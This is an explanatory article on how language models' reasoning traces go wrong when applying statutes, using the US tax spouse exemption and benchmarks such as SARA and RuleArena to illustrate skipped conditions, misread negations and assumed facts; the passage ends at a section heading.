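# Chain-of-Thought Errors in Applying Statutes: Skipped Conditions, Misread Negations and Unconfirmed Premises

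## Statutes as lists of conditions, and what a reasoning trace should do with them

A statute is a legal rule written by a legislature. Most statutes attach a consequence to a set of conditions, so that anyone who meets them owes a tax, gains a right or commits an offense. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) call applying such rules to facts "statutory reasoning" and count it among a lawyer's most basic tasks.

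Large language models, computer programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage, can attempt the same task. Given a statute and a few sentences about a taxpayer, a model will write a step-by-step analysis, called a chain of thought or trace, and then give an answer. The trace can read like competent legal work and still reach the wrong answer. Sometimes the model skips a condition, meaning that it never tests one of the rule's requirements. Sometimes it misreads a negation, applying a clause that contains "not", "unless" or "except" with the wrong sense or scope. Sometimes it relies on an unconfirmed premise, a fact that the case description neither states nor implies. Finding where these errors enter requires some idea of what a correct application looks like.

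### How a rule meets the facts

American lawyers often divide legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, illustrates the scheme with an invented lawsuit. Amy sues a company, BusinessMart, and the issue is where the company has its "principal place of business". BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida and keeps its headquarters in California. The rule, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is the place from which its senior officers direct it. The chief executive and the board work in California, so the answer is California. The sales and the factory don't affect the answer, though a layperson might have thought them decisive.

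That rule has a single test. A statute usually has several, and the application stage then breaks down into smaller steps:

1. Find the provision that governs the question.
2. Split it into its conditions, including any that sit in a definition elsewhere.
3. Match each condition to a fact, and mark it as met, not met or unknown.
4. Combine the marks in the way the provision's connecting words require.
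5. State the consequence.

The fourth step is ordinary logic. When "and" joins the conditions, the person must meet all of them, so one unmet condition is enough to fail. If no condition is unmet but one is unknown, the result is still unknown. When "or" joins them, meeting one is enough, and the person fails only if all are unmet. "Not" turns met into unmet and unmet into met, and leaves unknown as it was.

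### The spouse exemption

A short rule in the US tax code serves as a running example. Until the end of 2017, taxpayers could deduct a fixed sum, the personal exemption, from their income before calculating their tax, and could sometimes deduct a second one for a spouse. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put the normal value of each exemption at $4,050 for 2017 in *Five Things to Remember About Exemptions and Dependents for Tax Year 2017* (2018). A couple filing a joint return claimed one exemption for each spouse. Section 151(b) covers a taxpayer who does not file jointly with their spouse.

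In the official text, govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 151*, the taxpayer gets the additional exemption "if a joint return is not made" by the couple, provided that the husband or wife "has no gross income and is not the dependent of another taxpayer". Gross income is, roughly, income before deductions. A dependent is a "qualifying child" or "qualifying relative" under section 152, in most cases someone whom the other taxpayer supports. Let G stand for the spouse's gross income in the year, D for "the spouse is another taxpayer's dependent" and J for "the couple made a joint return". The rule is then

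(G = 0) ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬J

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". English puts all three conditions negatively, but the first is just an equation, which leaves two negated terms. Income is either zero or it isn't, and D and J are each true or false, so there are eight possible combinations. Only one of them earns the exemption.

Two more requirements are outside the formula. The word "spouse" implies a marriage, and under section 7703, a person legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married. A reader who stops at subsection (b) will miss section 151(e), which allows no exemption for a person "unless" the return includes that person's taxpayer identification number.

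Small changes in wording can change whether a condition holds. Before 1969 the first condition was a positive one, "if a separate return is made by the taxpayer", and Congress replaced it with the present negative one. If the taxpayer makes no return at all, the old condition fails and the new one holds. The IRS tip sheet words the condition differently again, requiring that the spouse "is not filing a tax return". If the spouse files a separate return, the couple has still made no joint return, so the statute's condition holds but the tip sheet's does not. A model that works from a remembered paraphrase may therefore test a condition that is not in the statute.

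The exemption is now worth nothing. In December 2017 Congress set the amount at zero for 2018 through 2025. A law of July 4, 2025 removed the end date, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Allowance of deductions for personal exemptions* record, and the IRS (2025) confirmed that personal exemptions stay at zero for 2026. The same law created a separate, temporary deduction of up to $6,000 for people aged 65 and over. The amended text, reproduced in the Bradford Tax Institute's *Internal Revenue Code Section 151(d)(5)*, keeps subsection (b) word for word. It also keeps a provision that the zero amount is to be ignored when another rule depends on whether a taxpayer is entitled to the deduction. A spouse can therefore still qualify for an exemption of zero dollars. The example below is set in 2017, when qualifying also saved money.

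### Chains of thought

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the prompt asks for only a yes or no, the model has to answer before writing any intermediate steps. Chain-of-thought prompting gets it to write those steps first, so that the answer can draw on them.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried two ways of getting GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write out its reasoning. They either put ten worked cases in the prompt, each with a line of reasoning written by a person, or added the sentence "Let's think step by step." One of their cases says that Bob is Alice's son and asks whether Alice bears to Bob the relationship in section 152(d)(2)(C), which covers a father, a mother or an ancestor of either. GPT-3 produced a good trace for this case. It wrote that Alice must be Bob's mother, restated the provision and concluded that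 it applied. But adding "Let's think step by step" did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose in some set-ups and fell in others.

A reasoning model needs no such prompt, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares several reasoning models with ordinary chat models. These include DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, but R1 was fine-tuned to produce long chains of thought for hard quantitative problems. A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to check each condition, but neither the prompt nor the training requires it to do so.

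### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob were married throughout 2017. Bob had no gross income that year and was nobody's dependent. Alice filed a return on her own, with Bob's taxpayer identification number on it, and Bob filed none. May Alice claim an exemption for Bob? A correct trace might run as follows:

1. Section 151(b) governs exemptions for a spouse. Alice and Bob were married in 2017, so Bob is Alice's spouse.
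2. The spouse must have no gross income. Bob had none. Met.
3. The spouse must not be the dependent of another taxpayer. Bob was nobody's dependent. Met.
4. The couple must not have made a joint return. Alice filed alone. Met.
5. Section 151(e) requires Bob's identification number on the return. Alice entered it. Met.
6. Every condition holds, so Alice may claim the exemption.

Here is one line for each of the errors, with the facts changed where the error needs it:

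- Skipped condition, where Bob is in fact his mother's dependent: "Bob had no gross income and the couple made no joint return, so Alice may claim the exemption."
- Misread negation, on the original facts: "The exemption depends on a joint return, and Alice filed alone, so she may not claim it."
- Unconfirmed premise, where the description is silent about Bob's income: "Bob looked after the children at home in 2017, so he had no gross income, and Alice may claim the exemption."

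The trace with the skipped condition ends in a false positive, a finding that the rule applies when it does not, and the trace with the misread negation ends in a false negative. The third is harder to classify because Bob may or may not have earned bank interest. If he didn't, the answer is correct by luck, and a researcher who scores only final answers will count it as a success. That researcher also can't tell from a wrong "yes" whether the model overlooked a condition or invented a fact to satisfy it.

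### What silence means

The line about Bob's income raises the question of how to treat unstated facts, which formal logic has to settle by convention. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the description does not state is false. If the description mentions no income, Bob had none, and if it mentions no other taxpayer who supports him, there isn't one. The alternative is to treat unstated facts as unknown, in which case the right response to a gap is to abstain, meaning to decline to answer because the input does not settle the question.

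Prolog, a programming language with a long history in legal software, normally makes the closed-world assumption. A Prolog program consists of rules and facts. The user poses a query, and the system works backward from it, looking for rules that would prove it and then for facts that would satisfy those rules. A simplified version of section 151(b) could look like this:

```
spouse_exemption(T, S, Year) :-
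    spouse(T, S, Year),
    gross_income(S, Year, 0),
    \+ dependent_of_other(S, T, Year),
    \+ joint_return(T, S, Year).
```

T is the taxpayer and S the spouse. The commas mean "and". The sign `\+` is Prolog's "not", which succeeds whenever the system fails to prove what follows it. If the facts leave out Bob's mother, the condition about dependents is met. If the program also computes gross income by adding up recorded payments, the total is zero when none are recorded, and Alice gets the exemption.

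Whether that is sensible depends on who wrote the description. The author of an exam question has usually included everything that bears on the answer, so silence can fairly count as "no". But if a client's first email to a tax adviser doesn't mention a spouse's income, probably nobody has asked about it.

### SARA

Much of the measurement in this field uses one set of exam-like questions, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA). Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) built it from the US tax code and presented it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They chose nine sections, including section 151, that cover tax rates, marital status, deductions and exemptions, dependents, and the federal unemployment tax. They cut highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and references to anything outside the nine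 sections. They kept the original numbering, including gaps, so SARA has sections 63(d) and 63(f) but no 63(e).

The team wrote two short descriptions of a taxpayer's situation for each subsection, one in which the subsection applies and one in which it does not, and a law professor vetted them. This produced 276 entailment cases, where the question is whether a statement follows from the facts and the statute. A typical statement is that section 7703(a)(2) applies to Alice for the year 2012. Each case is labeled "entailment" or "contradiction". In another 100 cases, the question is how much tax a person owes. The team made these by combining pairs of the earlier cases and removing the inconsistencies, and the answers range from zero to more than $2.2 million.

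The descriptions are brief, averaging about four sentences and 46 words, and the difficulty lies in the statutes. Holzenberger and colleagues count 50 provisions that contain an exception or substitute one term for another, 62 that refer to time and 55 that require arithmetic. Provisions nest up to six levels deep and often refer to one another, sometimes without naming the section they rely on. A word such as "household" may appear in one paragraph and again two paragraphs later, where it must mean the same household.

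The team also translated all of this into Prolog by hand, as other researchers had done with most of the British Nationality Act in 1986. The sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. The team can then query the program for the tax Alice owes in a given year. The Prolog version answers all 376 cases correctly, so the statutes and the descriptions, together with a few common-sense conventions (a marriage ends when a spouse dies, for instance), contain everything needed to answer them. But people had turned every sentence into a formula before the program started, so this result doesn't show that the task is easy for a machine. The team warns that small mistakes in such a translation can be catastrophic.

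SARA soon became a standard test. Jurayj and colleagues note that OpenAI used it when presenting GPT-4. Guha and colleagues included it in LegalBench, which collects tasks from 36 sources on subjects ranging from hearsay to privacy policies. More recently, *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) used the tax calculations to test a system of several cooperating models, and *Imprompt* (2026) used the yes/no cases to test a language for writing prompts as programs. Percentages from these studies are hard to compare because the researchers used different parts of the set and scored different things.

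| Study | SARA cases | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Holzenberger and colleagues | 100 yes/no and 20 tax cases held back for testing | Final outputs of models that write no trace; a tax figure passed if it was off by less than $5,000 or 10%, whichever was larger |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | The same 100 yes/no cases | Final labels; they also read some traces for errors |
| Jurayj and colleagues | All 100 tax cases | Final amounts, exact to the dollar, from the model directly or from a Prolog program it wrote |
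| *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* | 96 tax cases, as LegalBench has them | Final dollar amounts |
| *Imprompt* | All 276 yes/no cases | Final answers, from the model directly or from a program |

SARA's two-label format gives every case a definite answer, so a model that replies "the facts do not say" is never correct. The Prolog version gets every case right, so where a case depends on an unstated fact, the way it handles the omission must agree with the answer key. Testing on SARA can expose a model's false assumptions, but it doesn't reward the model for noticing that a fact is missing.

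### What SARA leaves out

The designers wanted to test the reading and application of rules without the disputes that surround real ones. This helps in studying errors, because when a model fails a SARA case, the cause can't be a vague word or a missing precedent. But it also means the set omits much of what lawyers do.

The largest omission is interpretation. Legal philosophers say that statutory language has an "open texture", meaning that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and no drafter can foresee them all. Blair-Stanek and colleagues give the example of *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a "vegetable" under a customs statute. Splitting that statute into conditions would have been easy but would not have resolved the dispute, which was entirely about whether one fact met one condition.

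The spouse exemption has the same problem. SARA treats gross income as the sum of all income and payments a person receives. The actual tax code excludes gifts, so if Bob's mother sent him $3,000 in 2017, Alice's exemption could depend on whether the money was a gift or pay for work he had done for her. SARA counts the payment either way. An adviser would ask which it was and look at what courts have said about gifts. Holzenberger and colleagues state that interpreting regulations and earlier judicial decisions falls outside their task, though in the BusinessMart example an earlier decision supplied the entire rule.

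SARA's yes/no questions also generally name the subsection to apply, whereas a client asks "can I deduct this?" and leaves the lawyer to find the provision. The tax calculations are closer to practice in this respect, since any of the nine sections may matter, but nine sections are a tiny part of the tax code. A correct SARA answer may also be wrong under current law, because the team simplified the text and Congress has since amended the original.

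Real case files are also messier. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, notes that a model's prediction may differ from the court's decision because of genuine ambiguity, complicated narratives or missing context, among other reasons. The study therefore ranks sound reasoning above predictive accuracy, and calls reasoning appropriate if it rests on the facts of the case and applies the relevant article by the standards of the court's case law. Someone has to read the trace to judge this, because an answer key like SARA's would not be enough.

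## Skipped conditions

Take the version of Alice and Bob's case in which Bob's mother supports him, so that he is her dependent for 2017. Alice asks a model whether she may claim an exemption for Bob, and the trace runs:

1. Section 151(b) covers exemptions for a spouse. Alice and Bob were married in 2017, so Bob is Alice's spouse.
2. Bob had no gross income. Met.
3. Alice filed on her own, so the couple made no joint return. Met.
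4. Alice's return includes Bob's identification number. Met.
5. Every condition holds, so Alice may claim the exemption.

The first four lines are correct, but the fifth is false, so Alice deducts $4,050 she isn't entitled to. Someone checking the trace against the facts will find nothing wrong until the words "every condition", and can catch the mistake there only by counting the conditions in the statute. The missing condition also takes the most work to test. Income, filing status and the identification number are facts about the couple and their returns, but testing dependency requires facts about Bob's mother and the definitions in section 152.

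Here the model never mentions dependency. It might instead quote section 151(b) in full, including the dependency condition, and then check only income and filing status. That trace looks more careful, and anyone who searched it for the word "dependent" would count the condition as covered, but the model has still not tested it.

A model can also establish a fact but fail to apply a rule that the fact triggers. Suppose a court had legally separated Alice and Bob under a decree of divorce. Under section 7703, they no longer count as married, but the model records the decree without applying that section and continues to treat Bob as Alice's spouse. A list of conditions drawn from section 151(b) alone would not have included section 7703, which becomes relevant only once the model has identified the decree.

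A skip does not always change the answer. When "and" joins the conditions, leaving one out does harm only if that condition fails. Had Bob been nobody's dependent, the same five lines would have ended in the right place. A skip in such a rule can therefore cause a false positive but not a false negative. (An exception that a model overlooks after the main route has failed can do the opposite, as the next section explains.)

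Checking only final answers will miss many skipped conditions. In half of SARA's yes/no cases, for example, the subsection applies, so a model can skip any condition and still answer correctly. In the other half, skipping a condition leads to a wrong answer only if that condition was the one that failed.

### Twelve conditions at 98%

Even a low rate of omission adds up over a long rule. If a model handles each of *n* conditions correctly with probability *p*, and the conditions are independent of one another, the chance that it handles all of them correctly is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

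0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

A model that gets each of 12 conditions right 98% of the time produces a fully correct analysis in about 78% of cases. At 95% per condition, this falls to 54%, and at 99% it rises to 89%. To get 95% of whole analyses right, the model would need about 99.6% accuracy on each condition. Twelve is a plausible number, since the tax problems in *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models must work from folders of rules and records, need 12.2 rules on average.

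The failures are probably not independent, since errors may cluster in hard cases. At one extreme, all the failures fall in the same 2% of cases, and the other 98% are clean. At the other, no two failures fall in the same case, so 12 × 2% = 24% of cases contain one and 76% are clean. The true figure therefore lies between 76% and 98%, and the estimate of 78% is near the low end.

The 98% may also be an average over conditions that the model handles with very different reliability. A model could handle eleven conditions perfectly and miss the twelfth 24% of the time. Its average would still be 98%, and 76% of its analyses would have no misses, but a reviewer who knew which condition was the weak one would need to check only that condition.

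DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that tests tax-filing agents, found that the stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few tax issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its own average, though this counts errors of every kind, not only omissions. *LEGO* (2026), which analyzes errors in legal reasoning, notes that a prerequisite missed early may show up later as a wrong legal effect, so one omission can look like two separate errors.

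### Counting missed rules in tax calculations

Measuring omissions directly requires a list of the rules each problem needs and a way to tell which of them a response used. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) provides both for 816 problems about airline baggage fees, basketball transactions and US income tax. The test is from December 2024 and its scores are outdated, but few later studies separate missed rules from misapplied ones as clearly.

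The tax part has 300 problems, split into three levels of 100, with more forms at each level. The team treated each line of an IRS form, with its instructions, as one rule. They gave the models the forms and a taxpayer's details and asked for a step-by-step calculation. GPT-4o then copied the figures from each response into a structured record, which the team compared with the output of a program that computes the tax. The evidence therefore depends on how GPT-4o read the written responses.

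If R is the set of rules a problem needs and U the set a response applies, the measures are:

- Rule recall: the share of the rules in R that the response applies, |R ∩ U| / |R|.
- Application correctness: the share of the rules in U that the response carries out correctly.
- Precision: the share of the rules in U that the problem needs, |R ∩ U| / |U|.

Recall is the share of needed rules that a response applies, so skipping a whole rule lowers it. A response that claims a credit without checking the income limit has still applied the rule, so the mistake lowers correctness, not recall. Accuracy is scored separately and measures whether the final amount is right. A response that applies nine of ten needed rules has a recall of 90% but very probably gets the tax wrong.

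With no worked example in the prompt, the tax results were:

| Model | Level 1: recall, accuracy | Level 2: recall, accuracy | Level 3: recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.9%, 1% | 91.8%, 0% | 85.2%, 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100%, 32% | 94.0%, 2% | 86.6%, 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 42% | 95.7%, 7% | 90.8%, 0% |
| o1-preview | 100%, 72% | 98.1%, 28% | 97.6%, 19% |

On the easiest problems, GPT-4o missed no rules but still got 58% of the answers wrong, so omission can't explain those failures. Omission matters more when problems involve more forms. From the first difficulty level to the third, GPT-4o's recall fell by nine points and its application correctness by only two. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recall fell by two points and correctness by almost eight, which suggests that it mostly found the rules but made mistakes applying them.

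Precision was 100% for every model at every level. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to tax rules being easy to tell apart. Their method may also have contributed, because GPT-4o was filling in a fixed list of form lines and had little opportunity to record a rule that didn't apply.

The tax rules that models missed most often were, in order, the education credits, the American opportunity credit (for college costs), net profit from self-employment, the credit for children and other dependents, and the special calculation for qualified dividends. The team calls most of these rules "non-essential", meaning that they apply only in some circumstances, such as when a taxpayer has paid for college, whereas every return needs a total income. Average recall per tax rule was 90%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. This is the unequal pattern described above, and it is another reason to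 distrust a calculation that gives every condition the same 98%.

The baggage problems provide a simpler example. A bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two surcharges. For a bag weighing 98 pounds and measuring 64 inches, one response found the $200 and $30 surcharges but skipped this rule and added them to get $230, when the correct charge is $200. Responses skipped this rule more often than any other airline rule.

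### Later scores, and a skip in the answer key

Two papers from 2026 report new, seemingly contradictory scores on the tax problems. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested four models with downloadable weights and found that none got more than 10% right when prompted directly. But the responses averaged under 30 tokens, enough for an amount and hardly any visible working, so these results provide little evidence about how models perform when they write out their steps.

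In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) used the original prompts in November 2026 and got much higher scores. GPT-6 Luna answered 241 of the 300 correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 209, and Gemma 4 31B answered 195. The 2024 figures work out to 119 for o1-preview and 49 for GPT-4o.

They also found that the benchmark's own program skips a condition. The form tells the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is zero or less, but the program omits the zero rule. In one problem the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, which gives −$1,090. Other taxes exceed payments by $703. With the zero entered, the taxpayer owes $703, but the answer key listed a refund of $387, so the correct amount was marked wrong.

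Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised the scores to 261, 224 and 220. Xiao and Cai read the 61 responses that became correct and found that 48 state the floor explicitly, so in those the models had followed an instruction that the key's writers missed. The other 13 reach a zero subtotal without explaining it.

The audit also found that nine rule names in the annotations for the basketball problems are missing from the scoring program's list, so the program counts those rules as missed even when a response includes them. This affects 46 of the 216 basketball cases and makes their recall figures too low by an unknown amount.

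Both 2026 papers score final amounts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from missing fewer rules. RuleTrek gives a partial answer. Yuan and colleagues ran the same problems twice, once with the original rule documents, from which the model had to pick out what applied, and once with a verified list of the necessary rules and their connections. On the tax problems, the list raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 43% to 60% and that of HY3, a Tencent model, from 62% to 86%, so finding the rules was a large part of the difficulty for these weaker models. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, hardly gained, going from 85.9% to 86.4%, and still failed about one problem in seven when given all the necessary rules.

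### Missing steps and broken chains

Some legal tests have a fixed order of steps, so a missing step is easy to spot. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, a court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three law students and three language models checked GPT-5.4's answers for each step.

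When the prompt gave no list of steps, the students found the lawfulness step missing from about 10% of answers, and the model judges found it missing from about 18%. The students saw only 20 answers written under this prompt, so their 10% is about two answers. When the prompt set out the four steps, the students found lawfulness in 98% of answers and the model judges found it in all of them. GPT-5.4 could evidently apply the whole test but sometimes left part of it out. The graders saw only the final written assessments. OpenAI does not disclose the model's hidden reasoning, which came to about 1,700 billed tokens per case under the unguided prompt, so a step missing from the answer may have been present there.

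Marking a step as present can also overstate how well the model reasoned. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 had the list of steps and analyzed lawfulness at length. It wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference violates Article 10 whatever its aim, so a firm finding would have settled the case. GPT-5.4 moved on to the next step without making a firm finding, and it did not predict a violation on that ground. (The Court held the interference lawful, partly because the parties did not dispute the point, which GPT-5.4 could not have known.) The answer passes a count of steps, although the model clearly failed to act on its own result.

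Such failures are easier to isolate with invented rules, which no model can have memorized. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, wrote 4.94 million of them for a benchmark called RuleWorld. One problem asks how many "ashen frosts" a big fox has after someone places it in a celestial garden. The relevant rules are:

1. A big fox has seven ashen frosts.
2. Anything in a celestial garden is deeply starving.
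3. Anything deeply starving drops three forbidden voids.
4. For each forbidden void dropped, it also drops two ashen frosts.

The correct answer is 7 − (3 × 2) = 1, but the model answered 7. It applied the first rule, which contains the words "big fox" and "ashen frosts", and stopped. The words "celestial garden" in the question should have started the chain, but frosts don't come up until the chain's last link.

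Scores on the whole benchmark show the same pattern. With 1,000 rules written in plain English in the prompt, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 91% of questions that needed several rules side by side and 47% of those where one rule's result triggered the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% and 64%. The scores are based on final answers, so the errors include misapplied rules as well as missed ones. When Yu and colleagues supplied only the rules that each question needed, three other models averaged between 74% and 90% across all question types. Not having to search for the relevant rules helped a good deal, but the models still made errors.

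Real legal tasks contain chains of the same kind. *LEGO* describes models that discuss liability for breach before establishing that there is a valid contract, or assign liability for an injury before checking causation. Breach requires a contract, and the contract must meet the conditions for validity. If a trace starts with breach, every step after that can be correct and the conclusion still unsupported.

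Estimates of how often omissions cause failures depend heavily on who classifies the failures. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) examined 50 failed runs by AI agents, 25 applying the US federal sentencing guidelines and 25 assigning medical codes. Missing a required element, such as a mandatory reduction in the sentence calculation, was the main fault in five of the sentencing failures and none of the medical coding failures.

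*Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of agents that produce legal documents, found that 9.6% of the criteria GPT-5.5 failed concerned a missing rule, clause, standard or legal condition. A keyword program sorted the failures, checking for numbers and dates before rules. It would probably have counted a forgotten statutory deadline under dates, so the true share may well be higher.

### A deadline outside the question

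An agent can also test every condition that the question raises but still leave out something the client needed to know. Surge AI, which sells training data and expert labor to AI developers, published an example with its tax benchmark, *DAYJOB*, on October 27, 2026. In the example, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

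A homeowner can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if, among other things, she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent applied this residence test to both sale dates and correctly found that Anna would pass on either, but it did not tell her when she would stop passing. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the five-year window opens at the end of August 2022, and Anna lived in the condo for exactly two years after that. If she sold any later, she would fall short of two years and lose the exclusion. Property sales are sometimes delayed, and a delay of seven or eight months after January would be enough to disqualify her.

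OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five of its attempts, and Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. This pattern would be unlikely if each omission were an independent error with a 2% chance. It looks more like a stable difference in what each model treats as part of the task.

Strictly, Astra skipped no condition, since it tested the statute properly on both dates Anna asked about. The omission was in its advice, and a yes/no test such as SARA could never reveal it. But it arose much as the others did, because the analysis considered only the dates named in the question.

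The benchmark has 50 assignments in eight areas of tax practice, with 1,789 files in all and a median of 30 per assignment. Tax professionals wrote the assignments and the grading criteria. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Those figures sound worse than they are, because of the same compounding as before. To pass an assignment with 20 criteria, an agent can fail at most one. If it met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it would pass 39% of its attempts. The criteria also cover calculations, evidence and the finished document, so the pass rate doesn't measure omissions. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that models still need what its experts know. Anyone can check Anna's deadline with a calendar, but the overall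 score depends on the company's choice of assignments and threshold, so it calls for some caution.

### Why conditions go missing

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

The length of the text is the easiest possible cause to test. Zhou and colleagues took the simplest tax problems and added forms containing only zeros, which have no effect on the tax. Accuracy dropped sharply for every model. When they replaced the forms with the same amount of meaningless filler, accuracy stayed close to its original level. Length itself therefore seems to do little damage, and the harm seems to come from other rules that look as though they might apply.

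In later tests on RuleWorld, accuracy also fell when the pool grew from 100 rules to 1,000. *RuleWeaver* (2026), which tested 11 models mostly with their reasoning modes switched off, found that recall dropped by 12 points on average when the rules came from mixed sources. All of these experiments vary the number or variety of rules around the relevant one, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to skip a condition in a long provision than in a short one.

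Most of the cases in this section fit salience, the tendency to test whatever the question makes prominent. The fox problem mentions frosts, and the model used the rule about frosts. Anna named two dates, and Astra checked those two. In the tax problems, the most neglected rules were those that only some taxpayers need. Once the prompt had named lawfulness, GPT-5.4 almost never left it out.

Still, none of these studies varied salience while holding everything else fixed. In the tax problems, salience is confounded with difficulty, because the form for education credits appears only at the harder levels, which have more forms and more errors of every kind. A model may have missed the education credit because the problem had too many other steps.

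Early commitment means that a model settles on an answer or line of analysis too soon and then writes only what fits it. The best evidence comes from medical coding. In the failed runs that *Tasks over Application Manuals* examined, the agent usually chose the wrong term or family of codes near the start and then continued coherently down the wrong branch. Other runs stopped before a final check that nothing was missing. Early commitment would produce these failures, but the labels record only the first visible mistake, and a model that had misread the manual would fail in the same way. *Tergek* does not fit this explanation well, because there GPT-5.4 came close to a decisive conclusion and then failed to commit to it.

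The evidence is weakest on whether a condition's position in the text affects how often models skip it. Nair and colleagues mention, citing earlier work, that reordering the rules in a policy can change the outcome. In their own experiments, they changed the wording and tone of the questions but not the order of the rules. A researcher could run a simple, direct test by moving the dependency condition in section 151(b) from the end of its clause to the front, keeping the meaning the same, and counting how often models skip it in each version.

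## Misread negations and nested exceptions

A model can test every condition in section 151(b) and still get Alice's case wrong by misreading a negation. The exemption requires that the couple did not make a joint return. In the original example Alice filed alone, so J is false, ¬J is true and the condition holds. A model that drops the "not" treats a joint return as a requirement and refuses the exemption because there isn't one.

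The same slip can produce the opposite error. If Alice and Bob had filed jointly, section 151(b) would give Alice no extra exemption, but the version without "not" would give her one. Dropping the negation changes the result in two of the eight combinations of the rule's three conditions, creating one false negative and one false positive. Skipping the joint-return condition creates only the false positive.

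### The forms of statutory negation

Drafters have several ways of writing a negative, and each invites its own mistake.

| Wording | Effect | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "no" | Reverses a condition | The reader drops it, or applies it to too much or too little |
| "unless" | Holds back a result until some fact is present | The reader treats that fact as sufficient by itself |
| "except as provided in" | Gives way to another provision | The reader never looks up the other provision |
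| "other than" | Removes some members from a class | The reader leaves them in |
| "notwithstanding" | Prevails over the provision it names | The reader lets the named provision win |

Section 151(e) allows no exemption unless the return includes the person's identification number. The number is necessary but not sufficient, because the person must still satisfy subsection (b). A model that grants the exemption just because the number is on the return has misread "no exemption unless the number is included" as "an exemption if the number is included".

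"Other than" creates exceptions inside definitions, where they are easy to miss. Under section 152(d)(2)(H), a person who lives in the taxpayer's household can be a qualifying relative, and so a dependent, "other than" someone who was the taxpayer's spouse that year. Without those words, Alice's spouse Bob could become her dependent by living with her. "Notwithstanding" is confusing because the provision named after it is the one overridden. If a clause begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a), the fee is $50", the fee is $50 even if subsection (a) sets a different one.

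### How far a "not" reaches

Dropping a negation is a crude error. A model can also keep the "not" and misjudge its scope, meaning how much of the sentence it governs. Suppose a fee is due from any person who is "not a citizen or resident". With A for "citizen" and B for "resident", the words "not A or B" have two possible readings:

- Narrow scope, (¬A) ∨ B: the person is not a citizen, or is a resident.
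- Wide scope, ¬(A ∨ B): the person is neither a citizen nor a resident.

If B is false, both formulas reduce to ¬A and give the same result. If B is true, the fee is always due under the narrow reading and never due under the wide one. The choice of scope therefore changes the outcome for every resident and for no one else, so a test set without residents could not show which reading a model had used.

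Here the wide reading is plainly right, since under the narrow one citizens would have to pay to live in their own country. But if the fee is due from any driver "who is not insured or who has missed a payment", the narrow reading is right. The repeated "who" shows that the "not" applies only to the first condition, and this is also the reading that makes sense. No fixed rule for converting "not A or B" into logic would get both sentences right.

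### Exceptions turned into requirements

An exception normally helps one side of a dispute, and that side has to raise it. A model can instead require the other side to prove that no exception applies. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) gives an example from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Article 9 prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health records, unless a listed exception applies. The language model in the paper's system wrote a formal rule with a condition, "no_art9_exception", that held only if the facts established every item on a list: no vital-interests basis, no legal-claims basis, data not manifestly public, and so on.

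An exception should be presumed absent until someone shows that it applies, which is how Prolog treats `\+`. The generated rule instead required proof that each exception did not apply. It still produced correct outcomes because the case facts happened to state each of those negatives explicitly. In an ordinary file that did not mention vital interests, the condition would fail and the prohibition would not apply. This error appeared in a generated program, but a reasoning trace would make the same mistake if it applied a rule only after ruling out every exception.

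### The applicant aged 59

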